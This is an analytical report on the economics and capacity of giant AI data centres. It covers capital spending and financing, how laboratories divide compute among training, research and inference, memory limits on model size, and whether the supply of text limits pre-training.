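Only Abilene was running in April, with four of its eight buildings in operation. OpenAI had planned to expand it to 2.1 GW, but decided to put the extra capacity at other sites. Microsoft then took over the plan for 900 MW next door with the same developer, Crusoe. OpenAI's decision is therefore poor evidence of weak demand for data centres, though it shows that a company's plans can change even after construction begins.

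The seven sites add up to a little over 9 GW. At $30 billion per gigawatt of facility power, they would cost about $280 billion, little more than half of the $500 billion headline figure. The headline figure works out to about $54 billion per gigawatt, which is within Nvidia's range. It may therefore reflect more expensive chips, or include power plants and other things that Epoch AI's model leaves out.

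### What the largest companies spend in a year

Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta spent over $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 84 per cent more than a year earlier. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) compiles their guidance for the whole year.

| Company | Guidance in January 2026 | Guidance in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $200 billion | $220 billion |
| Google | $175–185 billion | $195–205 billion |
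| Meta | $115–135 billion | $135–145 billion |
| Microsoft | Over $140 billion (Fitzgerald's estimate) | $170 billion |
| Total | Over $640 billion | $720–740 billion |

These totals also include spending that has little to do with AI, such as Amazon's warehouses. The companies had spent just over $515 billion by the end of September, so the guidance implies $205 billion to $225 billion in the fourth quarter, about the same as in the third.

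Fitzgerald reports only early guidance for 2027, without numbers. Reuters' figures, quoted by The Next Web (2026) in July, put the rise in yearly capital spending by these four companies and Oracle at about $534 billion between 2025 and 2027.

Fairwater's $85.7 billion cost, spread over about five years of construction, is half of what Microsoft expects to spend in 2026 alone. Whether the largest companies can keep building therefore depends less on any one site than on how long they can sustain their total spending.

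### Who pays for it

Until recently these companies could pay for data centres out of the cash their businesses produced. Epoch AI found from official filings that capital spending by the same four companies and Oracle had grown by about 70 per cent a year since 2023, while their operating cash flow had grown by 23 per cent a year. On those trends, spending would overtake cash flow around the third quarter of 2026, though Oracle had already passed that point and Microsoft would not reach it until 2028.

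Alphabet, Google's parent company, was expected to begin spending more on capital than its operations bring in during early 2027, but it did so sooner. *Alphabet’s Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion* (Gerut, 2026) reports that in the third quarter of 2026 its capital spending was $51.4 billion and its free cash flow, the cash left after that spending, was minus $9.1 billion. The company is still profitable because accounting rules spread the cost of a building or chip over its life, whereas free cash flow counts the full cost when the company pays.

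The companies make up the difference by borrowing and selling new shares. By June, the five companies had raised $255 billion from investors in 2026, more than twice as much as in all of 2025, according to Axios' *Wall Street is raining unprecedented cash on the hyperscalers* (2026). They also use arrangements that don't appear as ordinary debt in their accounts. Usually a separate company borrows the money and owns the building, and the technology company promises to rent it. Meta is financing Hyperion through a $27 billion deal of this kind.

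On 26 November, the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) warned that this financing was "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". Financing is circular when, for example, a chip maker invests in an AI company that spends the money on the chip maker's products. If the AI company runs into trouble, the chip maker loses both an investment and a customer. The Bank said such connections made stress in one area increasingly likely to spread to another.

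The Bank of England expects the largest cloud companies to issue over $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, more than double the 2025 amount and about 8 per cent of all bonds from companies with good credit ratings. It also expects financing needs to grow further in 2027 (Morningstar, *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat*, 2026). This borrowing may also be pushing up interest rates worldwide, which would make future data centres more expensive to finance. Faisal (2026) reports in *Bank of England Warns AI's $4 Trillion Financing Web Could Spread Stress* that these companies' total exposure is just over $4 trillion. This figure combines their debts with obligations such as leases, purchase commitments and guarantees, and is not a forecast of losses.

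The Bank warned about what would happen if funding stopped, and also said that AI investment had supported global growth. In August, Epoch AI concluded from a study of Anthropic's expansion that finance was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to more computing capacity. The Bank's warning and Epoch AI's conclusion can both be right, because easy borrowing often makes a later fall worse.

### Whether demand justifies the spending

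Demand for cloud computing is growing quickly. Google Cloud's revenue doubled in a year to $31 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Revenue at Azure, Microsoft's cloud business, rose 48 per cent to $33.2 billion, according to InternetUA's *Техногіганти витратять $750 млрд на штучний інтелект попри уповільнення основного бізнесу* (2026).

If Google spends $200 billion in 2026, and chips and buildings account for the same shares as in Epoch AI's model, it will need roughly $41 billion a year to recover the money with a normal return. Google Cloud's annualized revenue is about $62 billion higher than it was twelve months earlier. That increase would cover the yearly cost of the new equipment and leave some money for electricity and staff. But if the chips lasted only three years, the yearly cost would be about $65 billion, slightly more than the increase in revenue.

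This comparison overstates the return on Google's AI spending because some of the growth has nothing to do with AI. The growth also came partly from equipment that Google bought in earlier, cheaper years, so revenue must keep rising just as fast to pay for the 2026 spending. But the comparison leaves out income from Google's own products, which use many of its chips.

Alphabet's market value fell by almost $500 billion after it reported results, which showed its slowest advertising revenue growth in five quarters. Amazon's advertising business grew by 11 per cent, the least since it began reporting the figure in 2022. These older businesses pay for much of the data centre construction, so a slowdown could force the companies to borrow more or build less even while demand for AI keeps growing. Strong cloud revenue justifies much of the building so far, but the case for the larger sites of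 2028 depends on several more years of similar growth.

### What could delay construction

Electricity is cheap compared with chips, but connecting to the grid can take years. Carnegie Endowment's *The Compute Coalition* estimates that a one-year delay would cost a 100-MW American data centre more than $500 million over its life. At the same rate per megawatt, a 1-GW site would lose over $5 billion, about eight times its yearly electricity bill in Epoch AI's model. Developers will therefore pay much more for power that arrives sooner. At least three Stargate sites are using their own gas plants to avoid waiting for a grid connection, and SpaceXAI put gas turbines for Colossus 2 just across the state border in Mississippi, possibly to get faster approval.

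In October, Microsoft cut its 2026 guidance by $5 billion because outside suppliers were late in delivering data-centre capacity, so at least part of the cut was not due to a lack of money or demand. Memory chips are also scarce, and when their prices rise, the same budget buys fewer servers. The investment bank Jefferies, quoted in *AI Capex Boom Strains Hyperscalers' Cash Flow, DRAM Makers Gain Power* (2026), says that only three suppliers remain for DRAM, the main type of computer memory, and that shortages have given them unprecedented power over prices.

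Local opposition has so far affected particular places more than the total amount of planned construction. Lordstown has banned future data centres, and residents have opposed the Michigan site. Uptime Institute's *Giant data centers 1H26* (2026) describes growing opposition and more intervention by legislators, but also reports 84 new proposals for sites of more than 100 MW in the first half of the year.

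Uptime Institute's *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (January 2026) predicts that developers will build only half of the proposed giant sites, and that only half of those will reach their planned power. That would leave a quarter of the announced capacity in use. Fairwater, Hyperion and most of the Stargate sites should do better than this average because they are in Epoch AI's database, which includes a planned site only once construction has started and the project has a significant chance of completion.

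## What a hundred-billion-dollar data centre could train, and what its chips do

If devoted to a single model for about three months, the largest planned sites could train it with several hundred times the compute used to train GPT-4. Their owners may never use them that way. At the few companies whose accounts outsiders could break down, final training runs for released models used a small share of the computing, and most of the rest went to research and serving customers.

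### From a site to a training run

The compute of a training run depends on four numbers:

training compute = H100-equivalents × 10¹⁵ operations a second × fraction achieved × seconds

An H100 can perform at most about 10¹⁵ operations a second on 16-bit numbers. A site with 1.4 million H100-equivalents, slightly fewer than Colossus 2 has now, would therefore have a peak of 1.4 × 10²¹ operations a second. No run reaches the peak, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from each other. At 35 per cent of the peak, the site would perform 4.9 × 10²⁰ operations a second. Over a run of 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, it would perform about 4 × 10²⁷ operations, roughly 200 times the estimate for GPT-4.

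In November 2025, Epoch AI forecast that the finished Fairwater and Hyperion sites would each have 5 million H100-equivalents. The same calculation gives a training run of 1.5 × 10²⁸ operations at either site, about 750 times as many as for GPT-4. The two runs would be 7 and 25 times as large as the rough estimate for GPT-6 Astra. Under the re-fitted Hoffmann formula, they would lower the reducible loss by about 30 and 44 per cent, provided the developer had enough good text.

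The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | 1.4 million H100-equivalents | 5 million H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Whole site, 35% of peak, 100 days | 4.2 × 10²⁷ | 1.5 × 10²⁸ |
| 15% of peak | 1.8 × 10²⁷ | 6.5 × 10²⁷ |
| 165 days | 7.0 × 10²⁷ | 2.5 × 10²⁸ |
| 8-bit numbers | 8.5 × 10²⁷ | 3.0 × 10²⁸ |
| A quarter of the site | 1.1 × 10²⁷ | 3.8 × 10²⁷ |

The 35 per cent is somewhat optimistic. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, assume between 15 and 35 per cent for pre-training on H800s, a version of the H100 with slower connections, and Microsoft AI achieved about 20 per cent on newer chips. The longer run of 165 days is the top of Epoch AI's range for GPT-4.5. Chips can do about twice as many operations a second with 8-bit numbers. Each operation is less precise, however, so a comparison with GPT-4 then overstates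 the new model's advantage.

The estimate depends most on the share of the site used for the run. Engineering limits keep the other assumptions within a factor of about two of the starting case, but a company can give a run all of a site or a twentieth of it. GPT-6 Astra's run used more than 100,000 chips at Abilene. If each chip counts as 2.5 H100-equivalents, that is about a quarter of the site's current computing capacity.

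Reinforcement learning would also lower the total, because generating attempts uses the chips less efficiently. Denain and Wu assume that reinforcement learning runs at 5 to 20 per cent of peak, and at only 1 to 10 per cent in their appendix. If the smaller site spent 50 days on pre-training at 35 per cent of peak and 50 days on reinforcement learning at 10 per cent, it would perform 2.7 × 10²⁷ operations. Pre-training would account for 78 per cent of those operations but only half of the time.

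### How laboratories divide their compute

The most detailed breakdown covers OpenAI's spending in 2024, before the largest sites existed. Epoch AI compiled it from press reports of documents that OpenAI had shown to investors. OpenAI spent nearly $7 billion renting computing power, of which $1.8 billion was for inference and about $5 billion for research and development. Epoch AI estimated that the final training runs of the models released from the second quarter of 2024 to the first quarter of 2025, including GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, cost about $500 million, or a tenth of the spending on research and development.

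GPT-4.5 probably accounted for most of that. Epoch AI estimates that its training run used 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. Using 65,000 chips for 125 days at $2 per chip-hour would cost $390 million. The other $4.5 billion of research and development spending went to experiments, synthetic data, basic research and models that OpenAI never released.

These shares are approximate because the documents were from September 2024 and contained forecasts for the end of the year, and because Epoch AI had to guess over how many years OpenAI had spread its research costs. The shares also exclude what Microsoft spent running OpenAI's models in its own products.

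Two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, published their research spending when they went public in January 2026. Denain and Wu estimate that final training runs took 22.6 per cent of that spending at MiniMax and 12.3 per cent at Z.ai. A company behind the frontier can copy methods that others have tested, so it should need fewer experiments and spend a larger share on final runs. Only MiniMax fits this expectation. Without its video models, its share would fall to about 12 per cent, so the difference between the companies may mean little.

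Pre-training probably takes a larger share of compute than the final runs alone suggest. Final runs include post-training, but much of the experimentation consists of pre-training smaller models, as Magic did before its largest run. No company has published how much of its research compute goes to such experiments.

More recent figures are larger but less detailed. For 2025, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) splits OpenAI's compute roughly evenly between inference and R&D, whereas R&D had a larger share in 2024. The split excludes the compute used to run OpenAI's models on other companies' cloud services, which Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates would add about 25 per cent to OpenAI's total. If all of that compute were used for inference, inference would have taken about 60 per cent of the combined total.

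The best evidence for 2026 is Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its share sale. The company's compute and infrastructure cost $8.945 billion in the first half of the year, up from $2.334 billion a year earlier, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). Most of the money went to research and development and less than a third to serving customers, according to Downing's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026).

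| Company and period | Compute spending | How it divides |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | Nearly $7 billion | About 73% research and development, including 7% for final training runs; 27% inference |
| OpenAI, 2025 | About $16 billion | Roughly half research and development, half inference |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | $8.9 billion | Most for research and development, under a third for serving customers |

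Anthropic's revenue in those six months was $16.3 billion, so it spent less than 18 cents of each dollar of revenue on compute for serving customers. This helps explain how a company whose customer base is growing so quickly can still use most of its compute for research. Its compute spending has since risen further, to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter alone, according to *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You, 2026).

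Final training runs seem to be a small part of research and development at Anthropic too. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that, according to Kaplan, most Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ operations to train. At 35 per cent of peak, 10²⁶ operations take about 79 million H100-hours. At $1.50 to $3 an hour, that costs $120 million to $240 million, or 1 to 3 per cent of what Anthropic spent on compute in the first half of the year. All the chips now at New Carlisle could perform that many operations in four days.

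"Most" may exclude the largest models, such as Claude Mythos, and reinforcement learning would make each operation more expensive. Even so, Kaplan's figure is strong evidence against judging the size of a company's training runs by the size of its data centres. Anthropic used New Carlisle when it was among the largest sites in the world, but could have trained most of the models it released that year at a much smaller site.

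Anthropic has also published a partial breakdown of its research compute, covering 13 to 20 July 2026. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that laboratories regularly report how they allocate compute. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) puts the share for safety work at about 6 per cent and the share for research carried out by AI at about 12 per cent. Neither figure gives the share for pre-training. The 12 per cent does show that part of a laboratory's research compute is inference, because AI agents doing research are trained models generating tokens.

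Pre-training's small share of spending can still pay for a very large run. At Epoch AI's standard yearly cost of $8.5 billion per gigawatt, using all of Colossus 2 for 100 days would cost about $2.9 billion. The finished Fairwater site would cost about $5.3 billion for the same period, or 11 per cent of the roughly $50 billion OpenAI has committed to compute for 2026. A company that rents its chips would pay more, since the owner wants a profit.

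### Work that needs one site and work that can be spread out

In pre-training, many copies of the network run at once, each on its own group of chips. Each copy processes a different part of the text and calculates a change to every parameter. The chips then average these changes across all the copies and apply the result, which keeps the copies identical. The next step cannot begin until this is done, so a slow connection anywhere delays the whole run.

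Suppose a model has 7 trillion parameters and uses 830 billion of them for each token. If the proposed change to each parameter takes two bytes, one copy of the model has to send 14 terabytes at every step. A connection between two sites that carried 10 terabits a second would take 11 seconds to send that much. With 100 million tokens per step, 100,000 H100s running at 40 per cent of peak would take about 12 seconds to do the calculations. If the sending and the calculations did not overlap, the run would take nearly twice as long as the calculations alone.

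The numbers are invented, but they show why developers prefer one site and why they can still use several. Developers can average the changes within each site first, so that only one set has to travel between sites, and they can send part of it while the chips are still calculating. They can also compress the changes or exchange them less often, though this may make the model worse. The GPT-4.5 run, for example, used several clusters.

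Reinforcement learning is easier to divide between sites. An attempt of 10,000 tokens takes up about 40 kilobytes, so a distant site can generate a million attempts and send back only 40 gigabytes. The site also needs an updated copy of the model from time to time, which for the model above would be 7 terabytes at one byte per parameter. Using a slightly older copy to generate attempts does little harm. Updating the model still requires closely linked chips, but the attempts, which take most of the compute at scale, can be generated elsewhere and on a different kind of chip.

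Customers' requests are even easier to spread across sites, because no request depends on another. A company needs only enough linked chips at each site to hold one copy of the model. Many research experiments are also independent of one another. In the 100 days its giant run would take, the smaller site could instead train about 200 models at once, each with as much compute as GPT-4 used.

A laboratory's total capacity is therefore a poor guide to the largest training run it could do. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic was using about 1.19 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 (90 per cent interval 0.84 million to 1.72 million). Only about 500,000 of these were at New Carlisle. The rest were at other sites and included Google's TPUs and Nvidia's chips as well as Amazon's Trainium. Using them all in one pre-training run would have required synchronising three kinds of hardware over long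 distances. The mixture matters much less for serving customers and running experiments.

### How chip memory limits the size of a model

A company with enough compute to train a very large model may still be unable to serve it cheaply. To generate a token, chips have to read the parameters they need from memory, which usually takes longer than the arithmetic. They can use each reading to generate tokens for many customers at once, but every conversation also needs memory for a record of its text so far. If the model fills nearly all the memory, few customers can share the chips and each token becomes expensive.

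Nesov sets out the consequences in a comment on *How to Update If Pre-Training is Dead*. They depend on the total memory of a group of chips that can exchange data at full speed. Until recently, Nvidia's servers connected eight chips in this way. The newer GB200 racks connect 72.

| Hardware | Chips linked at full speed | Memory | Model sizes that Nesov considers practical |
|---|---|---|---|
| B200 server | 8 | 1.5 terabytes | 1 to 3 trillion parameters on one to four servers |
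| GB200 rack | 72 | 13.7 terabytes | 7 trillion on one rack, 10 to 30 trillion on one to four |
| Rubin Ultra rack, expected in 2028 | 576 | 147 terabytes | No figure given |

A model with 7 trillion parameters takes up 7 terabytes at one byte per parameter. On a GB200 rack, that leaves 6.7 terabytes for conversations. Five of the older servers could hold the model with only half a terabyte left. Nine servers would have about as much memory as the rack and the same number of chips, but their chips would have to pass intermediate results between servers for every token, over much slower connections.

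Nesov uses this to explain GPT-4.5. He estimates that its pre-training took 3 × 10²⁶ to 6 × 10²⁶ operations, depending on the precision of the arithmetic. He assumes that a model using an eighth of its parameters for each token trains best on about 120 tokens per active parameter. At 5 × 10²⁶ operations, that ratio gives 830 billion active parameters and about 7 trillion in total. OpenAI released GPT-4.5 before it had many GB200 racks, so it would have had to serve a model of this size on hardware that was too small for it. That hardware would also have made it slow to train the model to reason, since reinforcement learning depends on generating long attempts at problems.

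This explanation fits GPT-4.5's high price and the lack of a reasoning version, which the earlier explanations of the pause did not fully account for. But it depends on a chain of guesses about the model's design, and OpenAI has never disclosed the model's size. Nesov also suggested that a reasoning version of such a large model might become GPT-5. Epoch AI later estimated that GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5, which is evidence against that guess but not against the general argument about memory.

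For the giant runs, Nesov's rule gives a model with about 19 trillion parameters at 4.2 × 10²⁷ operations and 37 trillion at 1.5 × 10²⁸. The smaller model would need at least two GB200 racks and the larger at least three, not counting memory for conversations. A single Rubin Ultra rack could hold either model with more than 100 terabytes to spare. A company that could train such a model before 2028 might therefore choose a smaller one and train it on more text, or train the large one only to distil it. Storing each parameter in half a byte would reduce the memory needed, but a sparser design, such as Kimi K3's, has more parameters for the same amount of computation.

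Larger memory would make pre-training more attractive even if the number of operations stayed the same, because companies could then afford to sell the models they trained. Racks that look built for inference may therefore make a larger pre-training run worthwhile.

### What the building boom is for

People who see the boom as preparation for larger pre-training runs can point to the growth of training hardware. Nesov puts the largest training system at 7 × 10¹⁸ operations a second in 2022, 10²⁰ in 2024 and 10²¹ at Abilene in 2026, which is roughly a twelvefold increase every two years. Another twelvefold increase would bring it to 1.2 × 10²² in 2028, but he thinks that may take somewhat longer. The finished Fairwater site would have less than half of that. Epoch AI forecast in November 2025 that the largest run two years later could use about 2.5 million H100-equivalents if training runs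 kept growing at the same rate. Few if any sites will be that large by then, so such a run would probably need more than one.

Others see the sites mainly as capacity for inference, and there is good evidence that demand for inference increasingly exceeds supply. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (April 2026) concluded that even record spending was not buying enough compute to meet demand. In *The Epoch Brief* (2026), Luke Emberson and Jaime Sevilla of Epoch AI estimate that the number of tokens the world can generate is growing 3- to 4-fold a year, while demand seems to be growing about 10-fold. The two rates are hard to compare directly, but the hourly price of renting a GPU rose by about 30 per cent in the first months of 2026, as one would expect in a shortage.

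The shortage doesn't show who wants the chips, because laboratories also compete for them to do research. Anthropic's accounts count against the simple view that chips are mainly used for inference, since the company used most of its compute for research and development despite extraordinary growth in customers. Nor do they support the view that chips are mainly used for pre-training, if most of its models took fewer than 10²⁶ operations.

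The kind of hardware companies buy is no clearer evidence. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the world's capacity for agentic inference, in which models work through long tasks, grew 4.6 times in a year, while computing capacity grew 2.6 times. Newer chips have evidently improved faster at generating tokens than at raw arithmetic. Faster token generation is as useful for reinforcement learning and AI research agents as it is for customers' agents.

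Much of the construction does not serve the leading laboratories. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta's AI laboratory and xAI together probably used less than half of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025. Some of the rest went to other cloud customers and to the systems that choose posts and advertisements on social media. Total capital spending is therefore especially weak evidence about pre-training.

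The size of individual sites is better evidence of pre-training. A company that wanted only to serve customers could build many smaller data centres wherever it found power, while pre-training gains most from having the chips together. But a large site also has practical advantages, such as a single power plant and a single set of permits, and its owner can change its use later. The number of sites suggests other uses. OpenAI would need one or two of the seven Stargate sites for its largest run, and only for part of the year. The rest would be useful mainly for inference and research.

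The use of a site can change quickly. xAI built Colossus 1 in Memphis and used it for its own models, but in 2026 it agreed to rent the whole site, about 300,000 H100-equivalents, to Anthropic, together with part of Colossus 2, for up to $15 billion a year. Anyone who assumed in 2025 that the chips in Colossus 1 were for xAI's next training run would have been wrong about which company would use them, and possibly about whether they would be used for training.

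Anthropic's long-term commitments are also much larger than the cost of any plausible training run. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, reports that the company intends to set up its own data centres as well. Downing puts its chip contracts at $800 billion, though the two totals may cover different things. Even $567 billion would pay for about a hundred 100-day runs on the finished Fairwater site, at the owner's cost, so most of the money must be for other work even if Anthropic does several runs of that size.

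Even if pre-training stopped improving models, construction would probably continue for some time, because customers and researchers would still want the chips. If so, the building boom is weak evidence that companies expect much from pre-training. But it does let them do much larger training runs if they want to, without having to justify building a whole data centre for a single model.

Records of what the chips do would distinguish between the two readings far better than satellite images would. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies log each job's type, chip-hours, model and data, and publish totals that auditors could check. They think extra safeguards could keep the error to about 6 per cent, even if a company tried to cheat. Because they aim to verify a slowdown in AI development, their example of a public disclosure puts all research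 that makes models more capable in one category. To learn how much of a site's computing goes to pre-training, outsiders would need the more detailed records behind that disclosure, with final runs and experiments counted separately.

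## Whether there is enough text to keep scaling

The finished Fairwater site could perform about 1.5 × 10²⁸ operations in 100 days, but a training run of that size would also need an enormous amount of text. Ilya Sutskever thinks pre-training in its present form will end because the supply of text is limited, however many chips companies buy.

### Sutskever's argument

At the NeurIPS conference in December 2024, Sutskever argued that pre-training as the field knew it must end. Computing power keeps growing through better hardware, better algorithms and larger data centres, he said, but the supply of text does not keep pace. The Decoder's *OpenAI co-founder says AI is reaching "peak data"* quotes him as saying "we have but one internet", and he compared text to fossil fuel. In his account, pre-training had worked by increasing compute and text together, which developers can't keep doing once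 they have used the whole internet.

The conclusion needs every one of these premises: that compute grows, that text doesn't, and that a larger run needs more text.

In November 2025, Ilya Sutskever told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, that data was "very clearly finite". He expected companies to turn to "souped-up pre-training", reinforcement learning or something else. Compute was already so large that he doubted another hundredfold increase would transform everything, though he was certain it would make a difference. He saw a more fundamental problem in how much worse models generalise than people. A 15-year-old has seen a tiny fraction of the text a model has and knows far less, but understands it more deeply. If he is right, the shortage of text is partly due to current learning methods, which need far more of it than people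 do.

Sutskever gave no date for the end of pre-training and did not say that loss had stopped falling. In the interview, he mentioned that Google's Gemini team seemed to have found a way to get more out of pre-training. Two days after reporting on the interview, The Decoder updated *Ilya Sutskever says a new learning paradigm is necessary* (2025) with a clarification he had posted on X. He wrote that current methods would keep bringing improvements and would not stall, but that "something important" would still be missing.

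### How much text a giant run needs

At 20 tokens per parameter, the number of parameters is the number of tokens divided by 20. Putting that into the rule for training compute gives

tokens = √(20 × training compute / 6)

A site slightly smaller than Colossus 2 could do a run of 4.2 × 10²⁷ operations in 100 days. That run would therefore use about 120 trillion tokens, and the Fairwater run would use about 220 trillion. Microsoft AI trained its recent model on about 34 trillion.

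*Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) points out that developers usually train the models they deploy on more than 20 tokens per parameter, to reduce the cost of running them. Even so, the 7-billion-parameter K2 Horizon model used only about 22 trillion tokens. Exceeding 20 tokens per parameter strains the supply of text only when a developer also does it for its largest models.

Mixture-of-experts models probably need more text as well. Each expert learns only from the tokens the router sends it, which average about 2 per cent of the total in Kimi K2. In the lecture *Synthetic Data Powering Pretraining*, Tramel (2026), an Nvidia researcher who works on generating training data, argues that the need for text therefore grows with the total number of parameters. This is consistent with Nesov's assumption of 120 tokens per active parameter for a model that uses an eighth of its parameters at a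 time.

| Kind of model | Tokens per active parameter | Tokens for 4.2 × 10²⁷ operations | Tokens for 1.5 × 10²⁸ operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense, compute-optimal | 20 | 120 trillion | 220 trillion |
| Dense, trained on more text to make it cheaper to run | 100 | 265 trillion | 500 trillion |
| Mixture of experts, one parameter in eight active | 120 | 290 trillion | 550 trillion |

The last row is probably the most realistic because nearly all large models are now mixtures of experts, but its ratio of 120 is the least certain of the three. The table counts every token the model processes, including repeated data.

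### How much text there is

The standard estimate comes from Epoch AI. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024) puts the usable stock of public human-written text at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90 per cent interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion.

Villalobos and colleagues started from the size of Google's index, about 250 billion pages. An average page has about 7,000 bytes of plain text, and a token takes up about four bytes. Allowing for the uncertainty in each number, they estimated that the index holds 510 trillion tokens. They judged that developers could use between 10 and 40 per cent of this without making their models much worse. They then raised the figure because a model can learn from the same text more than once.

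The estimate of 300 trillion tokens already includes an adjustment for training on the same text more than once. That adjustment multiplied the stock by between two and five, so the estimate probably represents only 60 trillion to 150 trillion unique tokens. Assuming four passes over the 300 trillion would therefore count the repetition twice.

At 20 tokens per parameter, 300 trillion tokens are enough for a run of 2.7 × 10²⁸ operations, nearly twice the size of the Fairwater run. At Nesov's ratio, they are enough for only 4.5 × 10²⁷ operations, which just covers the smaller run but not the Fairwater run. If the true stock is 100 trillion tokens, there is too little text for either run at either ratio.

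Villalobos and colleagues expected developers to use up the stock of text between 2026 and 2032, most likely in 2028. Epoch AI does not seem to have revised this estimate since, but it had already revised an earlier one. In 2022 it counted only about 10 trillion tokens of high-quality text and expected developers to run out by 2024. The internet did not grow much over those two years, but developers learned to use more of it. Epoch raised its figure after other researchers found that carefully filtered web pages could be better training material than collections of books and papers, and that training on the same text repeatedly did little harm.

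The estimate of 300 trillion tokens may also be too high. Most open datasets start from Common Crawl, a public archive with about 130 trillion tokens. The same filter would leave 13 trillion to 52 trillion of those, and Tramel estimates that about 15 trillion are usable. Most of the text in Epoch AI's estimate is therefore on pages that developers would have to collect themselves, and the estimate assumes that these pages are about as good as those in the archive. Google presumably has most of them already, but a smaller company may never get them.

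The size of the stock has only a modest effect on when text runs out. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) cites annual growth of about 3 per cent for web text and fourfold for pre-training compute. The text needed grows with the square root of compute, so it doubles every year. A stock twice as large would therefore last only about one more year, and the tenfold range in Epoch AI's estimate covers little more than three years.

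### Training on the same text again

The comparison with fossil fuel breaks down in one respect, which is that a developer can use text more than once. Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, trained more than 400 models to find out how much this helps. In one comparison, a model with 8.7 billion parameters went through 44 billion tokens four times. Its loss was only 0.5 per cent higher than that of the same model trained once on 178 billion different tokens. Muennighoff and colleagues fitted this formula to their results:

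useful tokens = U + U × R* × (1 − e^(−R / R*))

U is the number of unique tokens, R is the number of passes after the first, and R* is a constant estimated at about 15. The formula can be read as converting repeated text into an equivalent amount of new text.

| Passes over the text | Equivalent number of passes over new text |
|---|---|
| 2 | 1.97 |
| 4 | 3.7 |
| 8 | 6.6 |
| 16 | 10.5 |
| 40 | 14.9 |
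| Unlimited | 16 |

*Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings*, a 2025 paper that uses the same formula, points out that repeating a text can never make it worth more than 16 times its length, the limit shown in the last row.

A laboratory that had 100 trillion different tokens and wanted to process 550 trillion, as in the largest case above, would go through the text five and a half times. It would lose little by the repetition, getting the benefit of about 490 trillion new tokens. By this formula, text hardly limits even the Fairwater run.

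But Muennighoff and colleagues studied dense models, and repeating data seems to work less well for a mixture of experts. Tramel reports that, in practitioners' experience, performance begins to decline after about two passes over the data. If that holds at the largest scale, 100 trillion tokens of text would provide little more than 200 trillion tokens of useful training, far less than the Fairwater run would need. How many passes a very large mixture of experts can use is therefore one of the most important unknowns here. The leading laboratories may well know, but they haven't published it.

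### Getting more from a fixed amount of text

A model trained for too many passes over the same text starts to memorise it and gets worse at predicting other text. This happened after 44 passes in some of the runs by Muennighoff and colleagues, and their formula can't represent this decline. Researchers have since looked for ways to delay memorisation, assuming that the amount of text is fixed and compute is plentiful.

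Kim and colleagues gave their models only 200 million tokens. The best remedy they found for a single model was much stronger weight decay, which shrinks every parameter slightly at each step so that only patterns that keep recurring have a strong effect on the model. The best setting for their largest models was about 30 times the usual one. They also trained several models separately and averaged their predictions. They estimate that a laboratory using both methods could match the best result of ordinary training with about a fifth of the text. This saving is in addition to the gain from repetition, because the ordinary recipe already used the best number of passes through the text. Running eight models for every answer would take a lot of computation, but a single small model trained to imitate eight kept 83 per cent of the benefit.

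Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, had the model also predict text in which random tokens were hidden, which makes a passage harder to recognise. They estimate that this helped as much as having about 1.3 times as much text. They also tested the popular claim that diffusion models, which learn to fill in hidden tokens instead of predicting the next one, make better use of repeated text. With the usual weight decay, a diffusion model reached a loss of 3.60, against 3.88 for an ordinary model. With strong weight decay, the diffusion model's loss was 3.48 and the ordinary model's was 3.42, so most of the diffusion model's apparent advantage came from poor tuning of the ordinary model.

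In *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining*, Min (2026) trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on repeated passes over a billion tokens, and varied the batch size, the amount of text the model processes before each adjustment to its parameters. With large batches, the model stopped improving after 8 passes. Smaller batches raised this to 20, and further changes, such as cutting the documents into different passages on each pass, raised it to 32. Together, these changes lowered the loss from 3.124 to 2.946.

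Multiplying these gains together and applying them to a giant run would be a mistake, because the experiments used only dense models and at most 3 billion tokens, less than one 30,000th of what a laboratory with 100 trillion would have. Training with small batches also takes a very long time, because each adjustment has to wait for the one before. Extra chips can make each adjustment faster, but a developer can't divide a small batch among as many chips as a large one. Min roughly extrapolates that a model with 70 billion parameters and 10 trillion different tokens could need more than 20 years to get close to its best result. Averaging separate models should make better use of a giant data centre, because the models can train at the same time.

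A laboratory could also keep the text fixed and enlarge the network. Villalobos and colleagues calculate that this could improve the model as much as up to 100 times more compute would if text were plentiful, but that enlarging it further would bring no more improvement. Similarly, under the re-fitted Hoffmann formula, even an infinitely large network would have about half the reducible loss of a compute-optimal one trained on the same text. Both calculations are probably optimistic because they treat the penalty for limited text as the same for every model size, whereas Xu and colleagues found that it grows with model size.

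### Text written by models

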